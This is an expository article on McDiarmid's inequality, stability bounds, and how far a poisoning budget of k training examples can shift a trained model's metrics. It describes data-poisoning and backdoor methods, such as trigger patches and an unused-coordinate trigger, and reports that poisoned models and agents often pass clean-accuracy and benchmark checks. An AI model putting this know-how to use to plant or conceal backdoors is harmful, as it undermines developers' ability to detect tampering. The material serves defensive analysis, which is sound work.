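# McDiarmid's inequality and how far one poisoned training example can shift a trained model

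## What does McDiarmid's inequality say about a trained model?

McDiarmid's inequality is a theorem in probability theory about functions of many independent random inputs. If changing any one input can change the function's value only slightly, the value will usually be close to its average. Colin McDiarmid presented the result in his 1989 survey "On the method of bounded differences", and it is now a standard tool in combinatorics, computer science and learning theory.

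Suppose a developer trains a model on n examples and then measures how it behaves. The measurement is a function of the examples. Whether McDiarmid's inequality is useful here depends on how far a single example can shift the measurement. The largest possible shift also limits the damage a saboteur can do with one bad example, and this limit holds without the theorem.

### Poisoned training data

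The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines *data poisoning* as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, either by inserting samples or by modifying them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors as routes by which poisoned data can enter a training set.

Attackers usually have one of three aims. The oldest is to make the model worse overall. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for network worms. Two years later, researchers attacked spam filters by planting training spam full of words from legitimate mail, which made the filters block legitimate mail too.

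Other attackers want the model to make one wrong prediction, on an input they have picked in advance. They prefer to leave its other predictions unchanged, because a general fall in accuracy is easy to notice. The remaining aim is a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The first example, BadNets (2017), put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them as a chosen class. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, and then misclassified any image with the patch.

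The *poisoning budget*, k, is the number of examples an attacker may tamper with. The attacker can either replace k clean examples, which keeps the training set at size n, or insert k new ones, which leaves the clean data intact and increases the size to n + k. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, remark that a real attacker would have no control over the clean data, which favours insertion as a model of the threat, and that replacement is "notably easier" for the attacker. The measured gap may be smaller than that phrase suggests. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried both on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found replacement only slightly stronger. However, they removed clean examples at random, and an attacker who removed the most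 useful ones would presumably do better.

McDiarmid's inequality keeps n fixed, so it is naturally stated in terms of replacing examples rather than inserting them. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, observe that replacing examples is essentially as powerful as removing some and adding others, except that the total number of examples cannot change. A replacement is a removal followed by an insertion, so if neither step can move a result by more than a, a replacement cannot move it by more than 2a.

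### The metric, and three sources of chance

The training set is S = (x₁, …, xₙ). The *metric* F(S) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the behaviour of the model trained on S. Computing F(S) includes both training the model and testing it.

The choice of F depends on the kind of harm being considered. For a general loss of quality, F could be the error rate on ordinary inputs. For a single wrong prediction, it could be the probability that the model gives the attacker's preferred answer on the targeted input. A backdoor requires two metrics, a *clean metric* on ordinary inputs and a *triggered metric* on inputs that contain the trigger. An effective backdoor changes the triggered metric and leaves the clean metric unchanged, so limiting the change in the clean metric does not protect against it.

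Even among targeted attacks, success depends heavily on the choice of target. Xu and colleagues took 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and attacked each one once for every wrong label, for a total of 900 attacks. They poisoned 1 percent of the training data and repeated each attack over eight training runs. The average success rate was 79 percent, but 59 percent of the attacks worked every time and 17 percent worked in fewer than 40 percent of runs. Each of the 900 attacks targets a different metric, with its own sensitivity to poison.

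A model's measured test score can vary even without an attacker. One source of variation is the *training draw*, the particular n examples used for training. Another n examples from the same source would have produced a different model. The second is the *training seed*, which sets the model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. The third is the finite test set, which might happen to contain easy questions.

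*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) varied one source of variance at a time, with 200 seeds for each, and found that resampling the training data caused the most. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the data order. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), five runs of a language model with 50 million parameters differed mainly because of the seed, and less because of the limited size of the validation set. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark at ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs of a language model at roughly twice that.

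A longer test does not remove the noise from the training seed, because the seed affects every question at once, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out. The noise from sampling a model's answers at random does average out over more questions, because it is independent across questions.

McDiarmid's inequality can bound the variation that comes from the random draw of training data. To exclude the other two sources of variation, F(S) means the average over training seeds, measured on an unlimited supply of test inputs, unless a fixed seed is stated. Averaging over seeds also gives a steadier measure of one example's effect, since the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025). It also preserves worst-case bounds, because if one example can move F by at most c under every fixed seed, it can move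 the average by at most c.

Retraining a large language model with many different seeds is too expensive, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) acknowledges, so for such models the averaged F is clearly defined but can only be measured roughly. The average is also the wrong quantity when the attacker knows the seed, because that attacker can tailor the poison to a single run. Gao and colleagues distinguish such attackers from weaker ones who do not know the seed. The fixed-seed metric is the right one for the stronger attackers. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) fix the initial weights and the data order, and their guarantees hold for that one seed.

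### The statement

The *cap* cᵢ is the most that F can change when someone replaces example i with any other example, whatever the remaining examples are. In symbols,

|F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₙ)| ≤ cᵢ

for every choice of x₁, …, xₙ and every replacement xᵢ′. Mathematicians call this the bounded-differences property. If training shuffles the data at random and F averages over the shuffles, an example's position makes no difference, and a single cap c serves for all n examples.

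Now suppose the examples are independent random draws, and write E F for the average of F over all the training sets that might have come up. Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid's Inequality*, gives the theorem in its one-sided form. For any t > 0,

P(F − E F ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

The same bound applied to −F covers values far below the average. Adding the two gives the two-sided form,

P(|F − E F| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

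When all the caps equal c, the sum in the denominator is nc².

The theorem limits how far F is likely to be from its average, but it doesn't determine the average. It is therefore useful even when the average is unknown. Yufei Zhao's *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* describes a 1987 result by Shamir and Spencer on the number of colours needed to colour a random network so that no two linked points match. Without knowing the mean of this number, they proved that it is likely to fall within a window of order √n around the mean for a network of n points. For a trained model, not knowing the average is a limitation. If the caps are small, two developers who train on separate samples from one source will probably get models with nearly equal error rates, but both rates may be very high.

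### Why it holds

Suppose we reveal the training examples one at a time and update a forecast of F after each. The forecast after i examples, Zᵢ, is the average of F over the examples still hidden. Before any are revealed, Z₀ = E F, and after all n are revealed, Zₙ = F. This sequence of forecasts is a *Doob martingale*, named after Joseph Doob. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value.

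Let Dᵢ = Zᵢ − Zᵢ₋₁ be the revision to the forecast caused by example i. The revisions add up to F − E F, the quantity to bound. Each revision has mean zero given the earlier examples, because the previous forecast already averages over the possible values of example i.

Suppose a and b are two candidates for example i, and the earlier examples are already known. The forecast after either candidate is an average of F over all possible sequences of later examples. Because the examples are independent, each sequence has the same probability after a as after b. For any one sequence, the two training sets differ only in example i, so F differs by at most cᵢ, and the two averages therefore also differ by at most cᵢ. Given the earlier examples, all possible values of Dᵢ thus lie in an interval no longer than cᵢ.

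What remains is to combine the revisions. They could in principle all point the same way and carry F a distance of c₁ + … + cₙ from its average, but this is very unlikely, and a lemma of Wassily Hoeffding makes that precise. A random quantity D with mean zero, confined to an interval of length ℓ, satisfies E[exp(λD)] ≤ exp(λ²ℓ²/8) for any number λ. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the bounds multiply, starting from the last example and working back:

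E[exp(λ(F − E F))] ≤ exp(λ²(c₁² + … + cₙ²)/8).

Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can exceed a given multiple of its mean. Applied here, it gives

P(F − E F ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt + λ²(c₁² + … + cₙ²)/8),

and the choice λ = 4t/(c₁² + … + cₙ²) turns the right-hand side into McDiarmid's bound.

The combining step is the Azuma–Hoeffding argument. Its textbook form assumes that each revision is at most cᵢ in size, up or down, which allows an interval of length 2cᵢ and makes the exponent four times smaller. Zhao tells students not to care about this constant, which is fair advice in combinatorics, where n goes to infinity. The constant may matter to a developer with 10,000 examples, caps of 1/10,000 and a tolerance of 0.02, because the sharper bound on the probability is 0.0003, while the textbook form gives 0.14.

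Most of these ingredients are older than 1989. Raginsky and Sason (2015) trace the martingale approach from Hoeffding in 1963 and Azuma in 1967, through Milman and Schechtman in 1986 and Shamir and Spencer in 1987, to McDiarmid. *Details and Complements for Lecture 6* (2021), a set of teaching notes from Carnegie Mellon University, says that Hoeffding had indicated his bound should extend to martingales, and that Azuma seems to have been the first to work through the details. To apply McDiarmid's form, a user only has to check the caps and doesn't need to work with martingales.

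### How small the cap has to be

If F is the average of n = 10,000 independent numbers between 0 and 1, replacing one number moves F by at most c = 1/n = 0.0001, so nc² = 0.0001. The chance that F exceeds its mean by 0.02 or more is then at most exp(−8), about 1 in 3,000. By the two-sided bound, F is within 0.014 of its mean at least 95 percent of the time.

Now suppose F is a different function, with c = 1/√n = 0.01, so that changing one example out of ten thousand can shift the metric by at most one percentage point. Even with this small c, nc² is 1, and the bound on the probability that F exceeds its mean by 0.5 is exp(−0.5), or 61 percent. The two-sided 95 percent range extends 1.36 either side of the mean, but F always lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is *vacuous*, meaning true but useless.

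More data does not rescue the second function. Let α be the failure probability one is willing to accept. Setting the two-sided bound equal to α and solving for t gives

t = c √(n ln(2/α) / 2).

The guaranteed range is proportional to c√n, so it shrinks as n grows only if c falls faster than 1/√n. The table gives the 95 percent range for three rates at which c might fall.

| Cap c | n = 10,000 | n = 1 million | n = 100 million |
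|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.014 | 0.0014 | 0.00014 |
| 1/n^(3/4) | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 1/√n | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

No theorem could guarantee that every function with the last row's cap of 1/√n stays close to its average when n is large, although some do. Suppose we toss 10,000 fair coins, let H be the number of heads, and set F = 0.5 + (H − 5,000)/100, cut off at 0 and 1. Changing one coin moves F by at most 0.01, which is 1/√n. The standard deviation of H is 50, so in about a third of all draws H is at least 50 away from 5,000, and F is then exactly 0 or 1. The proportion is about the same with a million coins if we subtract 500,000 from H and divide by 1,000.

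The same arithmetic explains why F averages over seeds. The seed could instead be treated as another independent input with its own cap. But in general, changing the seed could move the metric across its whole range, so that cap would be 1. This would add 1 to the sum of squares and make the bound as uninformative as the one in the last row of the table. A finite test set widens the bound less. Each of 1,000 test questions can change a measured error rate by 1/1,000, so together they add only 0.001 to the sum. On their own, they would give a 95 percent range of about 0.043.

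### Any function, but not any data

The proof doesn't require F to be a sum or an average. Suppose a spell-checker accepts exactly the words in its training data, which consists of 10,000 independent draws from a dictionary of 10,000 equally likely words. Let F be the share of the dictionary that it rejects. This is the coupon-collector problem, which Zhao uses to illustrate the theorem. Repeated words make F a complicated function of the draws, but replacing one training word changes the number of rejected words by at most one. So c = 1/n, and F stays within 0.014 of its mean, roughly 0.37, at least 95 percent of the time.

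The requirement that the examples be independent is harder to meet. If a web scraper collects 10,000 copies of one page, the average of any feature of the training set is just the value for that page, so it does not concentrate, although its cap is still 1/n. Partial dependence is more common and weakens the bound less. If the 10,000 examples come from 100 independent websites, with 100 related examples from each, it is safest to treat each website as one input. For a plain average, the cap for each website is then 0.01, and the 95 percent range widens from 0.014 to 0.14. Poisoning can also break independence, since an attacker may read the clean examples before writing the bad ones.

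The cap has to hold for every possible input. An average of unbounded numbers has no finite cap, because changing one entry can shift the average by any amount. Sosnin and colleagues address a similar problem by assuming that injected examples lie in a bounded domain, which can be the whole input space if a developer clips the data beforehand.

Even a bounded domain can leave the cap on one example's effect too large to be useful. Suppose a metric jumps from 0 to 1 if a particular string of words occurs anywhere in the training set. If the string is very rare in clean data, replacing one clean example with another will almost never change the metric. But the cap must cover the largest change that one replacement could cause, which is still 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound. Zhao notes that the martingale argument itself only requires a limit on how far one example moves the forecast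 of the metric, after averaging over the examples still to come. For the rare string, that movement is tiny on clean data, but this does not limit an attacker, who can write the string into the training set.

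## Is it the cap or the inequality that limits an attacker?

The cap limits the attacker, because it bounds how far one training example can shift the model. McDiarmid's inequality assumes this cap, so a developer who wants protection against poisoning has to establish it another way, usually by analysing the training procedure. The developer can then bound the total shift from several poisoned examples by adding up their caps.

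### Swapping in the poison one example at a time

Suppose an attacker replaces k examples in a clean training set S to produce a poisoned set S′. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) measures the size of such an attack by *Hamming distance*, the number of positions in which two training sets of equal size differ. The Hamming distance between S and S′ is at most k.

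We can get from S to S′ in k steps by swapping in one poisoned example at a time. Call the sets along the way S₀, S₁, …, Sₖ, where S₀ is S and Sₖ is S′. Each set differs from the one before it in a single example, so F changes by at most c at each step, and

|F(S′) − F(S)| ≤ |F(S₁) − F(S₀)| + … + |F(Sₖ) − F(Sₖ₋₁)| ≤ kc.

This argument uses no probability, so the examples need not be independent, and the attacker may read the whole training set before choosing what to replace. If the attacker also knows the training seed, the same proof works with the fixed-seed metric and its cap. If the examples have different caps, the sum of the k largest caps replaces kc.

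For some metrics the bound is exact. Suppose F is the share of training emails labeled "spam", so c = 1/n. An attacker who relabels k legitimate emails as spam raises F by k/n, or kc.

Poisoned examples may also work together, so that many of them achieve what one could not. Imagine a metric that stays at 0 until the training set contains 250 copies of some phrase, and then jumps to 1. If the phrase is absent from clean data, swapping one example in a clean set changes nothing. But a set with 249 copies is one swap away from the jump, so the cap is 1. The proof passes through partly poisoned sets like this one, which is why the cap has to hold whatever the remaining examples are. (The same steps, read backwards, turn a successful attack into a lower limit on c, as a later section explains.)

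### What the inequality adds

Hanneke and colleagues note that a training set no longer consists of independent draws once someone has tampered with it. The two-sided bound implies that F, the share of heads in a million tosses of a fair coin, lies within 0.0014 of one half at least 95 percent of the time. An attacker who turns 10,000 tails into heads raises F by 0.01, which puts it outside that range in almost every draw. The inequality doesn't apply to the altered tosses, though it still holds for the original ones.

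The inequality does apply to one kind of attacker, an *oblivious* one, who corrupts the source before anyone draws from it. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) distinguishes this attacker from an *adaptive* one, who sees the sample before corrupting it. With an oblivious attacker, the developer's draws from the poisoned source are still independent, so F concentrates around its average for that source. The inequality does not bound how far this average is from the clean one.

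The cap c, the most that changing one example can move F, limits the attacker. Suppose the attacker changes the data source so that a fraction η of draws come out differently. A clean training set of n examples and its poisoned counterpart then differ in ηn examples on average, so the two averages of F differ by at most ηnc. If η is k/n, this bound is kc, the same as for changing k examples directly.

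Few real attackers can see the whole training set, but whether an attacker is oblivious or adaptive matters less than one might expect. Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that if an algorithm withstands an oblivious attacker, a developer can withstand the corresponding adaptive one by collecting a larger sample and running the same algorithm on a random part of it. The required sample grows only polynomially, although that can still mean a lot of data.

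To cover adaptive attackers, we can apply the inequality to the clean set and the cap to the attack. The distance from the poisoned result to the clean average is at most the distance from F(S′) to F(S) plus the distance from F(S) to E F. With probability at least 1 − α over the clean draw,

|F(S′) − E F| ≤ kc + c√(n ln(2/α)/2).

The attack can contribute at most kc, a bound that grows in proportion to the poisoning budget and always holds. The other term bounds the effect of an unusual draw of clean data, and that bound fails with probability at most α.

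The failure probability concerns only the random draw of the clean training set. If that draw is typical, the bound covers every training set within k replacements of it, so it holds even if the attacker inspects the data first. The developer also doesn't have to loosen the bound to account for the enormous number of possible attacks.

### A worked example

Suppose n = 1,000,000, c = 2/n = 0.000002, and the attacker replaces k = 250 examples. The attack can move F by at most 250 × 0.000002 = 0.0005. At α = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.0027, so the poisoned result lies within 0.0032 of the clean average at least 95 percent of the time. A developer who worries only about increases in F can use the one-sided bound, which replaces ln(2/α) with ln(1/α) and lowers the sampling term to about 0.0024. That is still nearly five times the largest possible effect of the attack.

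Both terms are proportional to the cap c, so their ratio doesn't depend on it. Under the one-sided bound, the attack term is larger than the sampling term when k exceeds √(n ln(1/α)/2), which is about 1,220 for a million examples and α = 0.05. This threshold is a smaller share of the data as n grows. The table compares the two terms for c = 2/n and α = 0.05.

| Examples n | Sampling term, one-sided | Attack on 250 examples, at most | Attack on 0.1 percent of examples, at most |
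|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 1 million | 0.0024 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| 100 million | 0.00024 | 0.000005 | 0.002 |

An attacker who controls a fixed share of the data can do the same damage at every dataset size, and the damage becomes easier to see as the sampling term shrinks. If the attacker instead controls a fixed number of examples, their influence shrinks as the dataset grows, provided the cap falls like 2/n.

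### Can a defender see the attack in the metric?

Suppose a defender can measure F exactly, knows its clean average, and raises an alarm whenever F exceeds that average by at least 0.0024. A clean model then causes a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time. In the worked example, a poisoned model can set off the alarm only if F was already at least 0.0019 above average before the attack. By McDiarmid's inequality, the chance of that is at most 15 percent, so the alarm will miss at least 85 percent of such attacks.

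A defender may be able to set a tighter threshold, because the sampling term is only an upper limit on the noise, which can be much smaller. Suppose F is twice the share of training examples that have some feature, cut off at 1, so its cap is 2/n. If one clean example in a million has the feature, a training set of a million contains about one, and the standard deviation of F over clean draws is only 0.000002. An attacker who adds the feature to 250 examples moves F by 250 standard deviations. Now suppose F is instead 2h − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1, where h is the share of heads in a million fair coin tosses. The cap is still 2/n, but the standard deviation is 0.001. Changing 250 tails to heads moves F by the same amount as before, which is now half a standard deviation, and even the best threshold with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect the change only about 13 percent of the time.

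An attack this small also does little harm, at least as measured by F. If F is an error rate, a shift of 0.0005 adds one error per 2,000 inputs.

In practice the defender has a finite test set, which widens the margin further. In the worked example the sum of squares nc² is 0.000004, and 10,000 independent test questions add 1/10,000, or 0.0001. The one-sided 95 percent margin grows from 0.0024 to 0.0125, which is 25 times the largest possible effect of the attack. The test set would need 250,000 questions to add no more to the sum than the training draw does.

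That margin holds for any error rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends estimating the noise from the scores, which gives a smaller figure. The standard error of an error rate p on m questions is √(p(1 − p)/m), so a model that gets 10 percent of 10,000 questions wrong has a standard error of 0.003. This is still six times the attack's effect, and it would take 360,000 questions to reduce it to the same size, 0.0005. Related questions need a further correction. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after allowing for the grouping.

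The training seed is another source of noise if the defender can train only once. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, with the same data and different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation on the underlying distribution was only 0.033 points. Different seeds led to errors on different images, which would mostly have averaged out over a larger test set.

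Some training procedures are much less stable. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, the estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution was 2.08 points, about 40 times the largest effect of the attack. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a language model with 3 billion parameters had average benchmark scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, a range of 0.5 points, which is ten times the attack's largest effect.

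A defender can remove much of this noise by giving two models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates that on HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to show a significant difference when the comparison ignores which problems each one solved. Pairing the answers and averaging over repeated attempts reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. To detect poisoning this way, however, the defender needs a comparable model trained on data they trust. If they had the clean set S itself, they could remove the noise from the training draw by training on both sets with the same seeds, but then they would have no reason to train on S′.

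### Looking at the wrong metric

So far the defender has been watching the metric the attacker wants to change. In a backdoor attack, the defender usually watches the metric on clean inputs, while the attacker changes the metric on inputs that contain the trigger.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, construct an attack on a linear classifier that has more input dimensions than the clean data use. For instance, every clean input might have a zero in its last coordinate, so the weight on that coordinate has no effect on clean inputs. The attacker takes examples of one class, puts a nonzero value in the last coordinate and labels them as the other class. A classifier that fits all the training data must learn to use that coordinate as a trigger, and it can still classify clean inputs correctly. Manoj and Blum prove that the poisoned examples' share of the training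 set can shrink toward zero as the set grows, as long as their number is large enough.

Experiments also show that a backdoor can work reliably while clean accuracy changes little. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors in several standard classifiers. On MNIST, clean accuracy changed by at most 0.0115 at any poisoning rate, while the trigger worked almost every time. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, the largest fall in clean accuracy was 0.033, for a linear classifier with 20 percent of its data poisoned, and the trigger worked more than 99 percent of the time.

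More elaborate models give a defender slightly more evidence of poisoning. *When the World Lies* (2026) planted backdoors in world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. It compared four poisoned models with seven clean ones on the checks a user would normally run. One poisoned model stood out, but the other three fell within the normal range on every check.

*SilentCall* (2026) tried to detect hidden backdoors in AI agents with four safety and factuality benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a poisoned model with 8 billion parameters scored within 0.3 points of a model fine-tuned on harmless data. The only sizeable gap appeared on one benchmark at one model size, and it could have come from the random seed, since there was only one clean run for comparison.

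### A perfectly steady metric can have a cap of 1

A developer who cannot prove a cap cannot reliably infer one from experience either. A small cap does make a metric steady, but the metric may also hardly move across a thousand retrainings on fresh sets of clean data when a single example could shift it a lot.

Recall the metric F that jumps from 0 to 1 if a particular string occurs anywhere in the training set. Its cap is 1. If the string never occurs in clean data, F is 0 for every clean training set, so it concentrates perfectly. Retraining on clean data any number of times would give no sign that an attacker could change F to 1 with a single example. A defender could measure F to find the attack immediately, or reject any example that contained the string, but only if they knew the string. Clean data likewise never show how the model would respond to the unused coordinate in Manoj and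 Blum's construction.

The argument also applies to experiments far more elaborate than retraining on clean data. In *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, Kim and Barber (2021) considered a tester who can run a training procedure on any data, including invented data, but cannot read its code. The tester wants to certify a fairly modest form of stability. Removing one random training example should change the model's prediction on a random new input by more than some tolerance at most a fraction δ of the time. Kim and Barber required that the tester wrongly certify an unstable procedure with probability at most α, for any procedure and any data.

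Their proof uses a data point that the tester will almost surely never try. It changes a stable procedure to produce a corrupted model whenever that point is in the training set, and changes the data source so that the point occasionally turns up. The altered procedure is unstable, but the tester will probably see the same results as before. A tester who rarely certifies the unstable version must therefore rarely certify the stable one too.

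If the tester has only as much labelled data as one training run uses, the chance of certifying a stable procedure is at most α/(1 − δ). For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this is 5.6 percent, barely better than certifying procedures at random 5 percent of the time. To be sure of certifying even a perfectly stable procedure, the tester would need at least 28 times as much data.

This property is much weaker than a cap because it concerns removing a random example. Hanneke and colleagues point out that a poisoner can choose which examples to change, and can change many of them to target a particular test input. *Uniform stability* is a cap on the change in loss at every test point. Kim and Barber call it "unsuitable as a target for statistical inference" because it has to hold for all possible datasets.

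There are only finitely many possible images or passages of text, so a tester could in principle try them all. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to finite data and finds that, when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only method that works for every procedure. This is infeasible for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of length 100.

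Experiments can still disprove a proposed cap, since one swap that moves F by 0.1 shows that c is at least 0.1. But proving a cap requires analysing the training procedure itself. Luo and Barber mention two methods simple enough to analyse this way, nearest-neighbour prediction and ridge regression, whose stability follows from how they compute their predictions.

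## For which training procedures can a cap be proved?

Developers can prove useful caps for averages and for convex models with strong regularisation. They can also prove caps for gradient descent, but these usually weaken as training runs longer, and for deep networks they depend on assumptions that ordinary training does not meet.

### Averages

As the first section showed, an average of n numbers between 0 and 1 has a cap of 1/n. A spam filter might record one such average, the share of training emails that are spam and contain the word "refund".

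A small change to the formula can make the cap useless. Suppose the filter instead records the share of *spam* emails that contain the word. This is still an average, but the number of emails in it now depends on the data. If a training set contains only one spam email, replacing it with another could move the share from 0 to 1, so the cap is 1.

Nearest-neighbour prediction gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, note that removing one example from a random training set changes the prediction on a random input with probability at most 1/n, since each input has only one nearest neighbour. But an attacker who knows the target input can add a mislabelled copy of it to the training set. The copy becomes the nearest neighbour and decides the prediction, so the cap for that prediction is 1, however large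 the dataset.

### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff proposed uniform stability, a cap β on the change in loss at every test point. It is strict enough to cover such attacks. They defined it for removing a training example. Replacing one can change the loss by twice as much, so the bounds below are twice theirs.

A test point is an input paired with a label, and β covers every such pair. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and F is its average over any collection of test points, the cap on F is at most β. The collection could consist of ordinary inputs with correct labels, or of inputs that contain a trigger, paired with the label the attacker wants. A small β therefore limits backdoors too, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger.

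The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this definition "deliberately stringent" and adds that much of the modern theory uses weaker or data-dependent versions. These versions can be enough to predict how a model will perform on new clean data, but one that averages over random examples has the same weakness as the nearest-neighbour result.

### Regularised convex models

A linear model gives each input a score by multiplying its features by a list of weights, w, and adding up the results. Regularised training chooses the weights that minimise

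(1/n) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) + λ‖w‖².

The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. We assume that the loss is convex in w, meaning its slope never decreases as we move along any straight line. We also assume that the loss on any one example changes by at most L per unit of distance in the weights.

Replacing one example removes a term with slope at most L/n and adds another such term, so the slope of the whole objective changes by at most 2L/n. At the old minimum the slope was zero, so it is now at most 2L/n. The penalty makes the slope rise by at least 2λ for each unit of distance, which puts the new minimum at most L/(λn) away. The loss on any test point changes by at most L times this distance, so

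β ≤ L²/(λn).

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved a bound of this form for kernel methods, which include linear models and support vector machines. With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 1,000,000, β is at most 0.0001, so 250 poisoned examples can raise the loss by at most 0.025.

The regularisation has to be fairly strong for this to work. At λ = 1/n the bound is already 1, and McDiarmid's range shrinks with more data only if λ falls more slowly than 1/√n. Strong regularisation also stops a model from fitting its data closely. Bousquet and Elisseeff accept this, and say that a stable procedure must tolerate a significant number of training errors.

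### Putting β into McDiarmid's inequality

Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted to bound the generalisation gap, not the effect of poisoning. This gap is the difference between a model's loss on new inputs and its loss on its training data. McDiarmid's inequality applies to the gap once we know its cap and can bound its average.

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one training example changes the test loss by at most β. The training loss is an average of n terms, and in n − 1 of them only the model changes, which moves the average by at most β. The term for the replaced example can change by at most 1, which moves the average by at most another 1/n. The gap between test loss and training loss therefore changes by at most 2β + 1/n.

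For the average, compare the loss on training example i with the loss on a fresh example. Both are independent draws from one source, so we can swap their names without changing any expected value. After the swap, the average gap is the expected difference in loss, on a single test point, between a model trained without that point and a model trained with it in place of another. This is at most β. With probability at least 1 − α, then,

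test loss ≤ training loss + β + (2nβ + 1) √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

In the example above, with α = 0.05, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most 0.25. Nearly all of this comes from β multiplied by √n.

Later work removed the factor of √n. Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák replaced β√n with √β in 2018, and a year later with β times logarithmic factors. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) reduced the problem to a general inequality for weakly dependent quantities, which left a single factor of log n. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed that factor. The bound is now of order β ln(1/α) + √(ln(1/α)/n), and the paper's explicit constants give 0.034 in the example instead of 0.25.

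The new upper bound cannot be improved much without more assumptions. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showed that the gap can be of order β + 1/√n with constant probability. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructed a stable procedure whose gap matches that bound, up to constant factors, for failure probabilities down to exponentially small ones. The procedure is artificial and typically needs a number of features exponential in n, so particular training methods may still do better.

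The sharper bounds apply to the gap and don't narrow the range for the test loss itself. Suppose a procedure always produces a model whose loss is the same on every input, and this loss equals the coin-tossing metric from the first section, which has a cap of 1/√n. The gap is then always zero, but the test loss is 0 after some clean draws and 1 after others.

A developer who has only the poisoned training set can still use the gap to bound the test loss. Replacing k examples changes the test loss by at most kβ and the training loss by at most k(β + 1/n), so it widens the gap by at most k(2β + 1/n), which is 0.05 for 250 poisoned examples. The developer can measure the training loss on the poisoned set, and the loss on clean test inputs will be at most 0.084 higher than this training loss, with probability at least 95 percent over the clean draw.

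### Gradient descent on convex losses

The bound for regularised models assumes that training finds the exact minimum. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) takes a fixed number of steps, T, and may stop well short of that minimum. At step t it picks a random training example and computes the gradient of that example's loss, which points in the direction the loss rises fastest. It then subtracts the gradient times a step size ηₜ from the weights.

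Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, studied how far two runs of SGD drift apart if they start from the same weights and make the same random choices, but their training sets differ in one example. Hardt and colleagues assume that every gradient has length at most L, and that moving the weights by a distance d changes a gradient by at most sd, for some smoothness constant s.

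At each step, the chance of picking the example that differs is 1/n. When this happens, the runs follow different gradients, and the distance between them grows by at most 2Lηₜ. At every other step both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and the step size is at most 2/s, such a step cannot push them further apart, because any difference between their gradients tends to pull them together. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2Lηₜ/n per step. Multiplying the final distance by L gives

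β ≤ (2L²/n) × (η₁ + … + η_T).

The changed example still affects the model much like a term in a sum, because its updates shift the model and the rest of training never enlarges those shifts.

The bound grows with the amount of training. With L = 1, a million examples and a constant step size of 0.001, one pass gives β ≤ 0.002 and ten passes give β ≤ 0.02. Regularisation stops this growth. Hardt and colleagues show that if the loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount, each step on a shared example shrinks the distance between the two models by a constant proportion, so old differences fade. The bound is then of order 1/(λn), as it is for the exact minimum, no matter how long training lasts.

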